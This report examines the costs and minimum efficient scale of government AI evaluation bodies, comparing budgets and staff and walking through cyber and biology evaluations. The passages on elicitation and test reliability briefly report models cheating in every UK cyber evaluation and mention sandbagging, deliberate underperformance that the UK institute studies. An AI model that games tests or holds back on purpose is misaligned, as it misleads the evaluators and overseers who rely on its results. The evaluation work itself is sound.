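# The minimum efficient scale of government AI evaluation bodies and the cost of duplicating them

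## What do government AI evaluation bodies do, and what would make one too small?

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Testers might check whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a company's network, and how easily a user can get around the restrictions its developer built in. These bodies differ between countries in name (safety institute, security institute, center, office), powers and size.

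### Origins and functions

The British body came first. The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). Until then, companies had only briefed officials on the risks of their models. At Bletchley they committed to independent testing, according to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024). The United States announced its own institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency.

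Others followed quickly. Japan set up an institute in February 2024, Singapore gave the job to an existing university centre, and the European Union gave it to its new AI Office. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form an International Network of these bodies. The Network has since dropped "safety" from its name. The AI Security Institute now lists ten members. Kenya has joined, and Germany and Italy, which signed in Seoul, are not on the list.

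Both founding bodies have changed names too. The British one became the AI Security Institute (the UK institute) in February 2025. The American one (the US center) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By November 2026 the US center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story.

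Government AI evaluation bodies mainly test models. In 2024 the UK institute was testing for misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking, the ability to act autonomously, effects on society such as manipulation, and the strength of safeguards. The official task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page also covers cyber, biological and chemical risks. It adds assessing rivals' models, including for hidden backdoors, and judging how far foreign competitors have come.

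Evaluation bodies also do work beyond testing, including research on methods and work on standards. The UK institute has given away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and optstop, a tool that continues a test where the estimate is still uncertain and stops it where more runs would add little (*Updates on AISI's work*). In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science set out shared guidance on automated evaluations, which score each answer without a human judging it (*Best Practice*, 2026).

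Government evaluation bodies also give advice. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It tracks that rate to help governments prepare, and it works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses.

The EU's AI Office is the only government AI evaluation body that also has enforcement powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand information from developers and apply sanctions (Variengien and Martinet, 2024, *AI Safety Institutes*). The other bodies depend on developers' cooperation.

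Few of them do all of this at the same depth. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues found that only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations, and that Japan planned to use tests from partners and do no research and development itself. A body that runs other people's tests can be much smaller than one that develops its own.

### One evaluation, from access to report

In July 2026 the UK institute and the US center jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their short report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is a useful example because it shows most of the usual steps in an evaluation.

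Testers first need access to the model. If a developer keeps the model on its own servers, they need the developer's permission, and testing before release (pre-deployment access) requires an agreement. CIO Dive reported that by May 2026 the US center had such agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Open-weight models are easier to test because anyone can download their parameters and run them. Kimi K3 fell in between because Moonshot had released it on July 16 but did not plan to publish the weights until July 27. The testers could use only a hosted version, so they ran a reduced set of tests.

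Next, the testers decide what harm they are worried about and which tests are relevant to it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, calls this risk modelling. If they are worried about inexperienced attackers, for instance, the prompts should read like ones such attackers would write. For Kimi K3, the testers picked two task suites (sets of tests for one kind of capability). ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks built on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It records how far a model gets from triggering a crash towards running code of its own choosing. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, on which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack.

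The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best. Testers rewrite prompts, give the model software tools, sometimes train it further, and find ways past its safeguards. They ran the American models in the comparison with system-level safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Each attempt on the simulated network was limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The UK institute has found that raising such limits changes the capability it measures.

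The runs are mostly automatic. On these suites, a program can check whether the model reached a milestone. A second language model usually grades open-ended answers against a rubric written by experts, and the institute calibrates that grader against human scores. People still have to review what happened in the runs, because a score earned by cheating doesn't measure the intended capability. In July 2026, the UK institute reported cheating by models in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

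A raw score means little without a comparison. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, reached step 11 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. The human baseline is the roughly 20 hours an expert would need for the whole attack.

The report came out on July 23, a week after the model. It gives error bars and explains that Kimi K3's is wider than the others because the model's overall estimate rests on ExploitBench alone. It also lists what the simulated network lacks, such as active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. The public does not always get this much detail, since the AI Security Institute says it cannot release all its results, some of which contain sensitive material.

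A week is fast for an evaluation. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing, which it called an ideal still in progress. The light round is automated and takes one to two weeks from start to report. The standard round includes manual elicitation and some expert probing, and the tests alone take one to two weeks. The elevated round takes several weeks and can include trials of whether people do better at a task with the model's help. Worrying results in a lighter round trigger a heavier one.

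In these tests, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that completes a task certainly has that ability, so a test establishes a lower bound on what the model can do (*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, 2024). Kimi K3's single full success therefore proves that it can achieve one. Its zero out of 41 on the hardest ExploitBench milestone shows only that these testers, with these tools and this budget, did not get the model to reach that milestone.

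### Minimum efficient scale

Economists have a way to judge when a factory is too small. As a plant grows from the smallest workable size, its cost per unit of output usually falls until the plant reaches a critical size, beyond which further growth makes no difference. Joe S. Bain, who measured this across American industry in the 1950s, called that size the minimum optimal scale in an encyclopedia article, *Economies of Scale*, though it is now more commonly called the minimum efficient scale.

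Bain attributes a plant's economies of scale to inputs that can't be bought in small amounts. A small plant has to pay for some machines and specialists in full even if it uses only part of their capacity. If a firm could buy every input in any quantity, the plant would have no economies of scale. Once a plant is big enough to use these inputs fully, growing further only duplicates them.

To find out how much this mattered, Bain sent questionnaires to managers in 20 manufacturing industries and followed up with interviews. One plant of minimum optimal scale would supply 10 percent or more of its market in six of the industries, and less than 5 percent in eight. Being smaller than that often raised costs only mildly. Plants at a quarter to a half of the optimal size had significantly higher costs in only about 40 percent of the industries. So there are two things to measure: the size at which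 the cost curve flattens, and how steep the curve is before that.

For an evaluation body the natural unit of output is a model tested. Call the fixed cost *F*. This is what the body pays however many models it tests, for example to build task suites and collect human baselines. Call the variable cost *v*. This is what each further model adds, mainly computing power and staff time for the runs. If the body tests *m* models in a year, then

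average cost per model = *F*/*m* + *v*

Suppose *F* is $4 million a year and *v* is $0.5 million. These figures are invented and only show the shape of the curve.

| Models tested in a year | Fixed cost per model | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00m | $4.50m |
| 2 | $2.00m | $2.50m |
| 8 | $0.50m | $1.00m |
| 16 | $0.25m | $0.75m |
| 40 | $0.10m | $0.60m |
| 80 | $0.05m | $0.55m |

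Going from one model to two saves $2 million per model, while going from 40 to 80 saves $50,000. Unlike Bain's curve, this one never goes flat, because *F*/*m* keeps shrinking. The minimum efficient scale therefore depends on how close to the minimum cost is considered close enough. The glossary of the Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Minimum Efficient Plant Size* entry is similarly inexact, requiring only that a plant come "relatively close" to the minimum. If the tolerance is a fraction *t* above *v*, the minimum efficient scale is *m* = *F*/(*tv*). With a tolerance of 10 percent that is 80 models a year here, and with 50 percent it is 16. The efficient scale is proportional to the ratio of *F* to *v*, so more expensive test suites raise it and more expensive test runs lower it.

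The fixed cost recurs because a test that every strong model passes can no longer rank them, so the body has to build new tests. Four closed models had already solved "The Last Ones" before Kimi K3, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. The body also cannot choose *m* freely, because developers release only a limited number of frontier models each year. Its average cost may still be falling when it has tested every one.

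George Stigler's *The Economies of Scale* (1958) proposed another way to find the efficient size, now called the survivor test, which doesn't use cost data. The abstract of *Optimum Plant Size in United Kingdom Industries* (1973) describes the method: sort an industry's firms into size classes at two dates and see which classes gained market share. Those classes are presumably the efficient sizes. For American steel, Stigler's method and Bain's gave roughly the same answer, a firm with about 2 percent of national output. The main criticism of the test is that success in a market often depends on other factors. The test also doesn't show how much a firm loses by being the wrong size.

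### Credible size and efficient size

Neither method can be applied to government evaluation bodies unchanged. The survivor test doesn't work at all, because they have no customers or market share to lose, and politicians set their budgets. The US center has about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding and has lost two directors since April 2026. It still exists, but its survival doesn't show what size would be efficient.

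Average cost has a different problem, which is that it doesn't measure whether the reports are reliable. An undersized steel mill still makes usable steel, though at a higher cost, and the buyer can check it, but an undersized evaluation body may produce a worthless report that looks like any other. Suppose the invented body above, which tests eight models a year at an average cost of $1 million, cuts its fixed spending from $4 million to $1 million. Its average cost falls to $0.625 million, which looks like a gain in efficiency. But if the lost money had paid for human baselines and elicitation staff, a model may now fail a test only because nobody tried hard enough to make it succeed. A minister who takes that result to mean the model is harmless is worse off than one with no report.

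That leaves two separate questions about size. The first is how large a body must be to pass the threshold for credible work, where others can rely on its findings in a given field. The second is its minimum efficient scale, the output beyond which average cost stops falling appreciably. Suppose that credible testing for hacking takes $4 million a year in fixed costs, plus $0.5 million for each model tested. A body that spends this and tests two models passes the threshold but pays $2.5 million per model, about four times as much as a body that tests 40. A body that spends only $1 million on fixed costs and tests 40 models has the lowest average cost of the three, at $0.525 million per model, but nobody should use its findings because it is below the threshold.

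An evaluation body is "credible" here if its findings support the specific claims made from them, such as that Kimi K3 trails the best American models at hacking. Requiring it to be able to declare a model safe would be too strict, because the UK institute, which has one of the largest teams in the world, wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for that. Size does not guarantee that a body meets even the more modest standard. Two established bodies worked on Kimi K3, but the hosting arrangement still left them with a small set of tests.

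The threshold also applies to each field separately. Results do not transfer well even within hacking, where the UK institute found that performance can vary greatly between kinds of task. They will hardly transfer to biology, which needs different experts and tests, so a body that adds a field takes on much of the fixed cost again.

Bain observed that factories in small countries used much the same techniques as American ones, so an efficient plant was about as big as in America and took up a far larger share of the smaller market. Most of these countries had plants that were too small. Evaluation bodies are in a similar position. A model's ability to break into a network does not depend on which government tests it, so a small country that wants to find out for itself needs roughly the same tests as a large one, apart from local matters such as language.

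## How large are the existing bodies?

The UK institute has a budget of at least £60 million ($80 million) a year and more than 100 technical staff, which makes it far larger than any other body with a clear yearly budget. The US center gets $10 million a year from Congress, and Singapore and Canada give theirs a little less. A clear yearly figure is hard to find for most of the others.

The best figures are for the UK institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) published a spending plan with a separate line for the institute in each year to 2029/30. The sums for the US center come from ABC News and from *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. Most of the remaining figures are weaker evidence because they come from a personal site, veda.ng, whose comparison relies partly on secondary write-ups.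 The Canadian and Australian totals are the sums their governments have announced. A dash in the table means that none of these sources gives a figure, though the government may have published one elsewhere.

| Body | Yearly budget | In US dollars | Technical staff | All staff | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £66m in 2025/26; £60m planned for 2026/27, before the October 2026 increase | $89m; $80m | over 100 | – | priority access to over £1.5bn of public computing |
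| US center | $10m, or about $15m with a loan | $10m; $15m | – | under a third of the UK institute's | – |
| EU AI Office | – (€46.5m to set it up in 2024) | – | – | over 125 | – |
| AI safety unit of the EU AI Office | – | – | – | – (part of the 125) | – |
| Japan | – | – | – | about 23 | – |
| South Korea | – | – | – | – | – |
| Singapore | S$10m | $8m | – | – | – |
| Canada | C$10m (C$50m over five years) | $7m | – | – | – |
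| Australia | – (A$29.9m in total) | – ($20m in total) | – | – | – |
| France | – | – | – | – | – |
| India | – (₹20.46 crore for a wider programme) | – ($2m in total) | – | – | – |

The pound conversions use the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gave £120 million as $161 million in October 2026. The other conversions are approximate.

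### The British budget and the October 2026 increase

The AI Security Institute's website gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, but the department's plan gives that sum for 2025/26 only. The plan then lowers funding to £60 million a year for four years, which a footnote describes as enough to maintain current operations. A flat £60 million will buy slightly less each year as prices rise.

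These are planned sums. DSIT warns that it may move money between years or programmes, and that readers should treat the figures as a guide. The plan covers only research and development money, so any other funding the institute gets would be additional.

The institute is large compared with its counterparts abroad, but it isn't a large item in British public science. In the same plan, the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards, gets £131 million in 2026/27, more than twice as much as the institute.

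The plan dates from October 2025. A year later, the government promised the institute an "additional £120 million" for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no time period for this funding, although it lists £10 million per year for research on how AI will change jobs. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, also gives no period for the UK institute's funding, but reports £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute.

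The institute's yearly budget depends heavily on the period the new money covers, which has not been stated. If the institute received all of it in 2026/27, its budget for that year would be £180 million. If the money were spread evenly over the four years of the existing plan, the budget would be £90 million a year. If it were spread evenly from 2027/28 to the end of the plan, the budget in those years would be £100 million, or about $134 million. These figures assume that "additional" means on top of the existing £60 million a year. If so, and if all the money arrives by 2029/30, the four-year total rises by half, from £240 million to £360 million, however the government divides it.

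*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports the sum as £120 million for the institute, omitting the word "additional". A reader could mistake this for the new yearly budget and conclude that funding had doubled, or for the whole budget to 2030 and conclude that it had been halved.

### Totals, loans and other people's money

The same problem occurs with older figures. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that £240 million would go to the UK institute. That matches the total for the four years from 2026/27, so reading it as a yearly budget would overstate the institute's size fourfold. Canada's C$50 million also covers five years. Australia's A$29.9 million is harder to use because the total alone doesn't give a yearly rate. If it covered four years, the usual horizon of an Australian federal budget, it would be about $5 million a year.

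The annual and total budgets reported for the same body are sometimes inconsistent. According to veda.ng, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the UK institute's budget in October 2024 at about £50 million a year, and £100 million in total through 2030. But £50 million a year from 2024 to 2030 would total about £300 million. The £100 million was the initial funding for the taskforce that became the institute, so it can't also be the institute's spending limit through 2030.

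Congress appropriated $10 million of the American center's roughly $15 million budget this year. The rest is half of a $10 million loan that Transformer says the center is receiving over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The $10 million appropriation is therefore a better guide than the total to what the center can count on. If the center has to repay the loan out of its own budget, it will have less to spend in later years.

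This probably explains why the one-eighth ratio from ABC News differs from Transformer's, which gives the UK institute almost six times the US center's funding. Neither shows its calculation, but £60 million is about eight times $10 million, and £66 million is almost six times $15 million. Other pairings of these four numbers give ratios from a little over five to nearly nine. A claim that one body is "eight times" the size of another therefore depends heavily on which year and which pot of money the writer chose.

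Larger errors come from counting other programmes' money as part of an evaluation body's budget. The British announcement in October was part of a package for AI safety and technology firms that Koopman puts at more than £700 million. The UK institute's £120 million is only about a sixth of that. The package also includes £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", and £40 million for a unit that will monitor and respond to AI agents operating outside their intended controls. Some of this work is close to the institute's own, and some may use its findings, but none of this money is the institute's.

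South Korea's 2026 budget has ₩10.1 trillion (about $7 billion) for AI as a whole. veda.ng warns against treating this as the budget of the country's AI safety institute, but gives no separate figure for the institute. In India, the nearest thing to an institute budget is the ₹20.46 crore (204.6 million rupees) allocated to the "Safe & Trusted AI" part of the national AI programme. This is about 0.2 percent of the programme's budget, and it has to cover the institute along with everything else under that heading.

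Computing power should also be counted separately from budgets. The AI Security Institute advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in two public programmes, the AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme. That figure is the size of the programmes, which also serve other researchers. It is more than 20 times the institute's yearly budget, and the institute can't spend any of it on salaries. Priority access is still valuable because it may spare the institute from renting machines at commercial prices. Comparing it with another body's computing would require knowing how many hours of processor time the institute uses, which its website doesn't give.

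Credits from AI companies raise a similar problem. HM Treasury says that OpenAI and Anthropic will support a new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in model credits, twice the £100 million of public money for the lab. Credits pay for using the donor's models, presumably at prices the donor sets, so their face value is a poor measure of what they cost the company. The lab, which will work on detecting biological threats, is also separate from the UK institute, so its credits don't belong in the institute's computing budget.

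### What the money and the staff do

A body also spends part of its budget on things other than testing. The UK institute has more than £15 million in grant funding for outside researchers, but it doesn't say over what period, or whether the grants come out of the £66 million. If they all came out of that sum in one year, they would take up almost a quarter of it. Grants can produce better safeguards or test methods, but a university group with a research grant won't usually be available to test a model that a company plans to release in two weeks.

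Singapore's safety institute grew out of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre received a larger grant in 2022, two years before it took on the role of a safety institute. Adding that grant to the S$10 million a year would count general research on digital trust as model testing.

The number of models tested gives a rough idea of the gap. DSIT (2026), in its annual report for the year to March 2026, says the UK institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute had then existed for a little under two and a half years, so this is around a dozen models a year. Dividing £66 million by 12 gives £5.5 million per model. This is closer to an upper limit on the cost of one evaluation than a good estimate of it, because the same money also pays for research on safeguards and alignment (getting models to behave as intended), for advice to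 ministers, and perhaps for the grants.

Headcounts are also hard to compare. The UK institute reports over 100 technical staff but gives no number for its policy, operations and strategy teams, so its total staff is larger by an unknown amount. Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times the staff of the US center but doesn't give either number. The center has roughly 30 technical staff if that ratio compares only technical staff, but its headcount could be higher if the ratio counts all of the institute's staff.

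The EU's AI Office employs more than 125 people, according to veda.ng. That makes it look bigger than the UK institute, but those staff work in six units, only one of which covers AI safety. That unit most resembles the UK institute, so its headcount would be the better comparison. In August 2026 the Office was also recruiting about 40 contract staff for enforcement. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, so it needs people who can handle legal cases as well as people who can test models. The €46.5 million in setup funding in 2024 doesn't help much with the comparison either, because it was a one-off sum for the whole Office, reallocated from existing funds.

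Bodies inside a larger organisation may have more resources than their own staff and budget figures show. Japan's institute sits within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and the US center within NIST. A host can supply offices, lawyers and computer systems, and lend scientists for particular projects, without any of this appearing in the smaller body's accounts. The US center's acting director is currently the head of NIST, whose salary presumably comes from outside the center's budget. Borrowed staff can also make a body look bigger than it is, if someone who spends one day a week there counts as a full member. Japan's figure of about 23 doesn't separate full-time from borrowed staff. The Japanese government has said it will double the institute's size and budget, but veda.ng found no audited figure confirming that it has.

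The published headcounts don't include the number of people who build and run tests in each field, which would be the most useful figure for judging whether a body is big enough. The UK institute lists seven examples of its research areas, ranging from cyber misuse to societal resilience. If it divided 100 technical staff evenly among them, each area would have about 14 people. The real division is surely uneven, and the list leaves out chemistry and biology, which the institute has also tested for. Still, this rough estimate suggests that even the largest body may have only a small team in any one field.

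### The spread, and who has published tests

Among the bodies with a usable yearly budget figure, the UK institute has about 11 times as much money as Canada's and 10 times as much as Singapore's. If the October increase added £30 million or £40 million a year, the UK institute would have about 17 to 19 times as much as Canada's. Even if India spent its whole allocation in one year and on its institute alone, that would be less than a thirtieth of the UK institute's budget. The widest measurable gap in staff is between the UK institute's 100 or more technical employees and the roughly 23 people at Japan's.

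The gap between the UK institute and the rest already existed in 2024, when the Center for Strategic and International Studies found that most of these bodies, except the UK's, had around $10 million a year. In veda.ng's judgment, funding for most of them hasn't changed since.

That comparison lists only the British and American bodies as having published tests of particular frontier models. It is one person's survey and could have missed a report in Japanese or Korean, but it fits what is known of the budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute has the longer record. One of its studies, featured on its homepage, compared the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. To measure a trend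 like this, a body needs comparable results for many models over more than a year, which are hard to get if it tests only occasionally.

The US center published its own assessments of the same two open-weight models in 2026, before it stopped publishing, as well as the joint report on Kimi K3. So a body with $10 million to $15 million a year and the backing of a large standards agency can produce tests of this kind. Singapore's institute has a budget of the same order, at $8 million, but the survey includes no comparable report from it, which suggests that money isn't the only factor. A government's priorities for its institute also matter, and Singapore has put effort into convening researchers from different countries.

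The difference between the two founding bodies is clearer for closed models. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* that the UK institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. Earlier that year, the documents that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but, as Transformer points out, none found by the US center. The center may have found some that weren't listed, because the developers decide what goes into these documents.

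## What does it take to test a frontier model credibly?

The price of a test run is a poor guide to the cost of a credible finding, because much of the money goes into preparing the test. On December 1, 2026, the UK institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 per run (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The network took five months to design, build and secure. A body has to pay for such preparation again whenever models become too capable for the test.

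### What makes a finding credible

Testers need enough access to answer their question. The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, so it measured the model's capability rather than what a member of the public could get it to do. If the institute had only had the public version, it would have measured a mixture of the model's ability and its tendency to refuse.

Good elicitation takes a separate round of work before the real test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try a model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose the software that gives the model its tools and fix failures unrelated to ability. Only then do they run the larger set that counts. Without this work, a failure is hard to interpret. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network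 on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but the institute acknowledged that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed that. A model may also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the UK institute has experimented with ways to detect it.

The number of runs matters because a model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. METR makes six runs of each task, about 1,000 in all. How many runs are enough depends on the claim. If attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, 12 successes out of 12 are good evidence, at the usual 95 percent level, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is above 78 percent. UK AISI and CAISI recorded one success in ten attempts for Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones",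 which is compatible with any true rate from 0.3 to 45 percent.

Showing that a model has a dangerous ability takes far fewer trials than showing that it probably doesn't. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, an evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence only that its success rate is below about 26 percent. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent with the same confidence takes about 300 failures in a row. Even at that rate, an attacker who can make a few hundred attempts would probably succeed at least once.

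A result also has to arrive before the decision it should inform. The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on November 17. METR's runs would in theory take about a day, but its whole process takes at least one to two weeks, mostly because software breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious runs.

Independence and openness to checking are harder to buy. In the autumn of 2026, METR was given a high level of access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected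 them, but outsiders can't check the reasoning. By contrast, METR publishes the analysis code and data for its measurements of public models, and at least two outsiders have used them to find weaknesses. An evaluation body may therefore have to choose between access to confidential evidence and publishing evidence that others can check.

### Task suites and human baselines

METR's main measure, the time horizon, depends entirely on human baselines. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays people to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For each model it then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* rises:

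chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* log *t* − *a*))

The horizon is the value of *t* at which *b* log *t* equals *a*, where the chance is exactly one half.

Expert labour is expensive. METR's contractors are software, machine learning or security professionals with about five years of experience on average. For a different study, METR assumed that expert labour costs $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate one attempt at an eight-hour task costs $1,200, and three attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $360,000. These figures exclude the cost of writing the tasks, recruiting the contractors and checking their work.

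Saving money when timing people on tasks can distort the result. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* says that contractors could drop tasks on which they were stuck, and that METR mostly stopped them at eight hours and averaged only the successful attempts. Someone who would have needed 12 hours is then left out of the average, so the task looks shorter than it is. METR thinks its estimates are probably too long, because a contractor new to a task lacks the background of someone who does that work every day. Both effects could be present, pushing the estimates in opposite directions.

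ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much such errors matter. Counting the failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

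A cheap baseline may therefore be good enough for a body that wants to tell ministers how fast models are improving, but not to support the claim that a particular model can do a week of an expert's work. Even with a perfect baseline, the time a task takes a human would not be an even scale of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in time.

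### Computing and simulated networks

Computing for hacking tests is still fairly cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve Zero Energy, while the earlier GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. The run featured in news reports, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50, was the best of 12. At the median cost, 12 runs would cost roughly $2,000 for the newer model and $5,000 for the older one.

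Other kinds of task cost far more. When METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, it allowed each run up to $10,000 in computing and operating costs, because the models had to carry out their own training experiments.

The philosopher Toby Ord found that people disagree widely about whether the cost of an agent's work is rising or falling as tasks get longer. For a fixed task, it seems to be falling. Zero Energy cost less than half as much with the newer Astra model. The private evaluator Irregular also found, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that successful runs were substantially cheaper than with GPT-5.6 Sol at the same assumed price per token. But an evaluation body benefits only if it keeps using the same tasks, and it has to keep moving to longer ones to test the newest models.

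The network is the expensive part of a test like Zero Energy. The UK institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In the institute's earlier networks, the builders left a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy has no such route and follows many standard defensive practices, so a model's success is more meaningful, but the network is harder to build.

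Even so, a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the builders intended. They still had no passwords, but in effect they started like an attacker who already had a foothold, so the result is weaker evidence about whether they could break in from outside. The next version will test the two starting points separately. The error got past a large evaluation body, a specialist firm and a national security agency, which suggests that a small team working alone would make more such errors.

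Zero Energy also has automated security controls but no human defenders, so it can't show whether a model would escape detection. Adding defenders would add a cost that, unlike the cost of the network, rises with the number of runs. Two defenders at $150 an hour each would cost about $55,000 for 12 runs of 15.4 hours, more than 25 times as much as running the model.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

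Some questions can only be answered with human subjects. Whether an AI model helps an untrained person produce a virus depends on that person's laboratory skills as well as the model's answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe what they say is the largest and longest trial of this question in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

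The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. A statistician then randomly assigned 76 of them to work with the internet alone. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, and blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't get outside help.

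The five tasks were using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks, which together model the essential steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Two couriers mixed samples from both groups under coded names, so the staff who judged them did not know who had used AI.

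Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a gap that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

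So few people finished that the trial can't rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard sample-size formula suggests a 90 percent chance would take around 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as the trial had.

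Hong and colleagues do not report what their trial cost, but its size allows a rough lower bound. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. At $15 an hour, the minimum wage in Massachusetts, their pay alone would be $340,000, before bonuses, staff, materials and eight weeks of a biosafety laboratory. With the same hours and wage, pay for a trial of 880 people would be nearly $2 million.

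The trial was also slow. Its results came out in February 2026, almost six months after the last session, and by then the companies had released newer models. A trial like this can't inform a decision about one release. It is more useful for checking whether cheaper tests, such as written questions about virology, predict what people can do in a lab. Hong and colleagues found a gap between the two, which is a reason for a body with only a written test to be careful about claims of real-world danger.

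Smaller studies can answer narrower questions. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because the pilot compares two models, nobody has to work without AI, which may become a practical advantage. In METR's follow-up study of software developers, some refused to take part or withheld the work they expected AI to speed up most, which made the results unreliable (*Progress Report*, 2026).

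### Secure facilities

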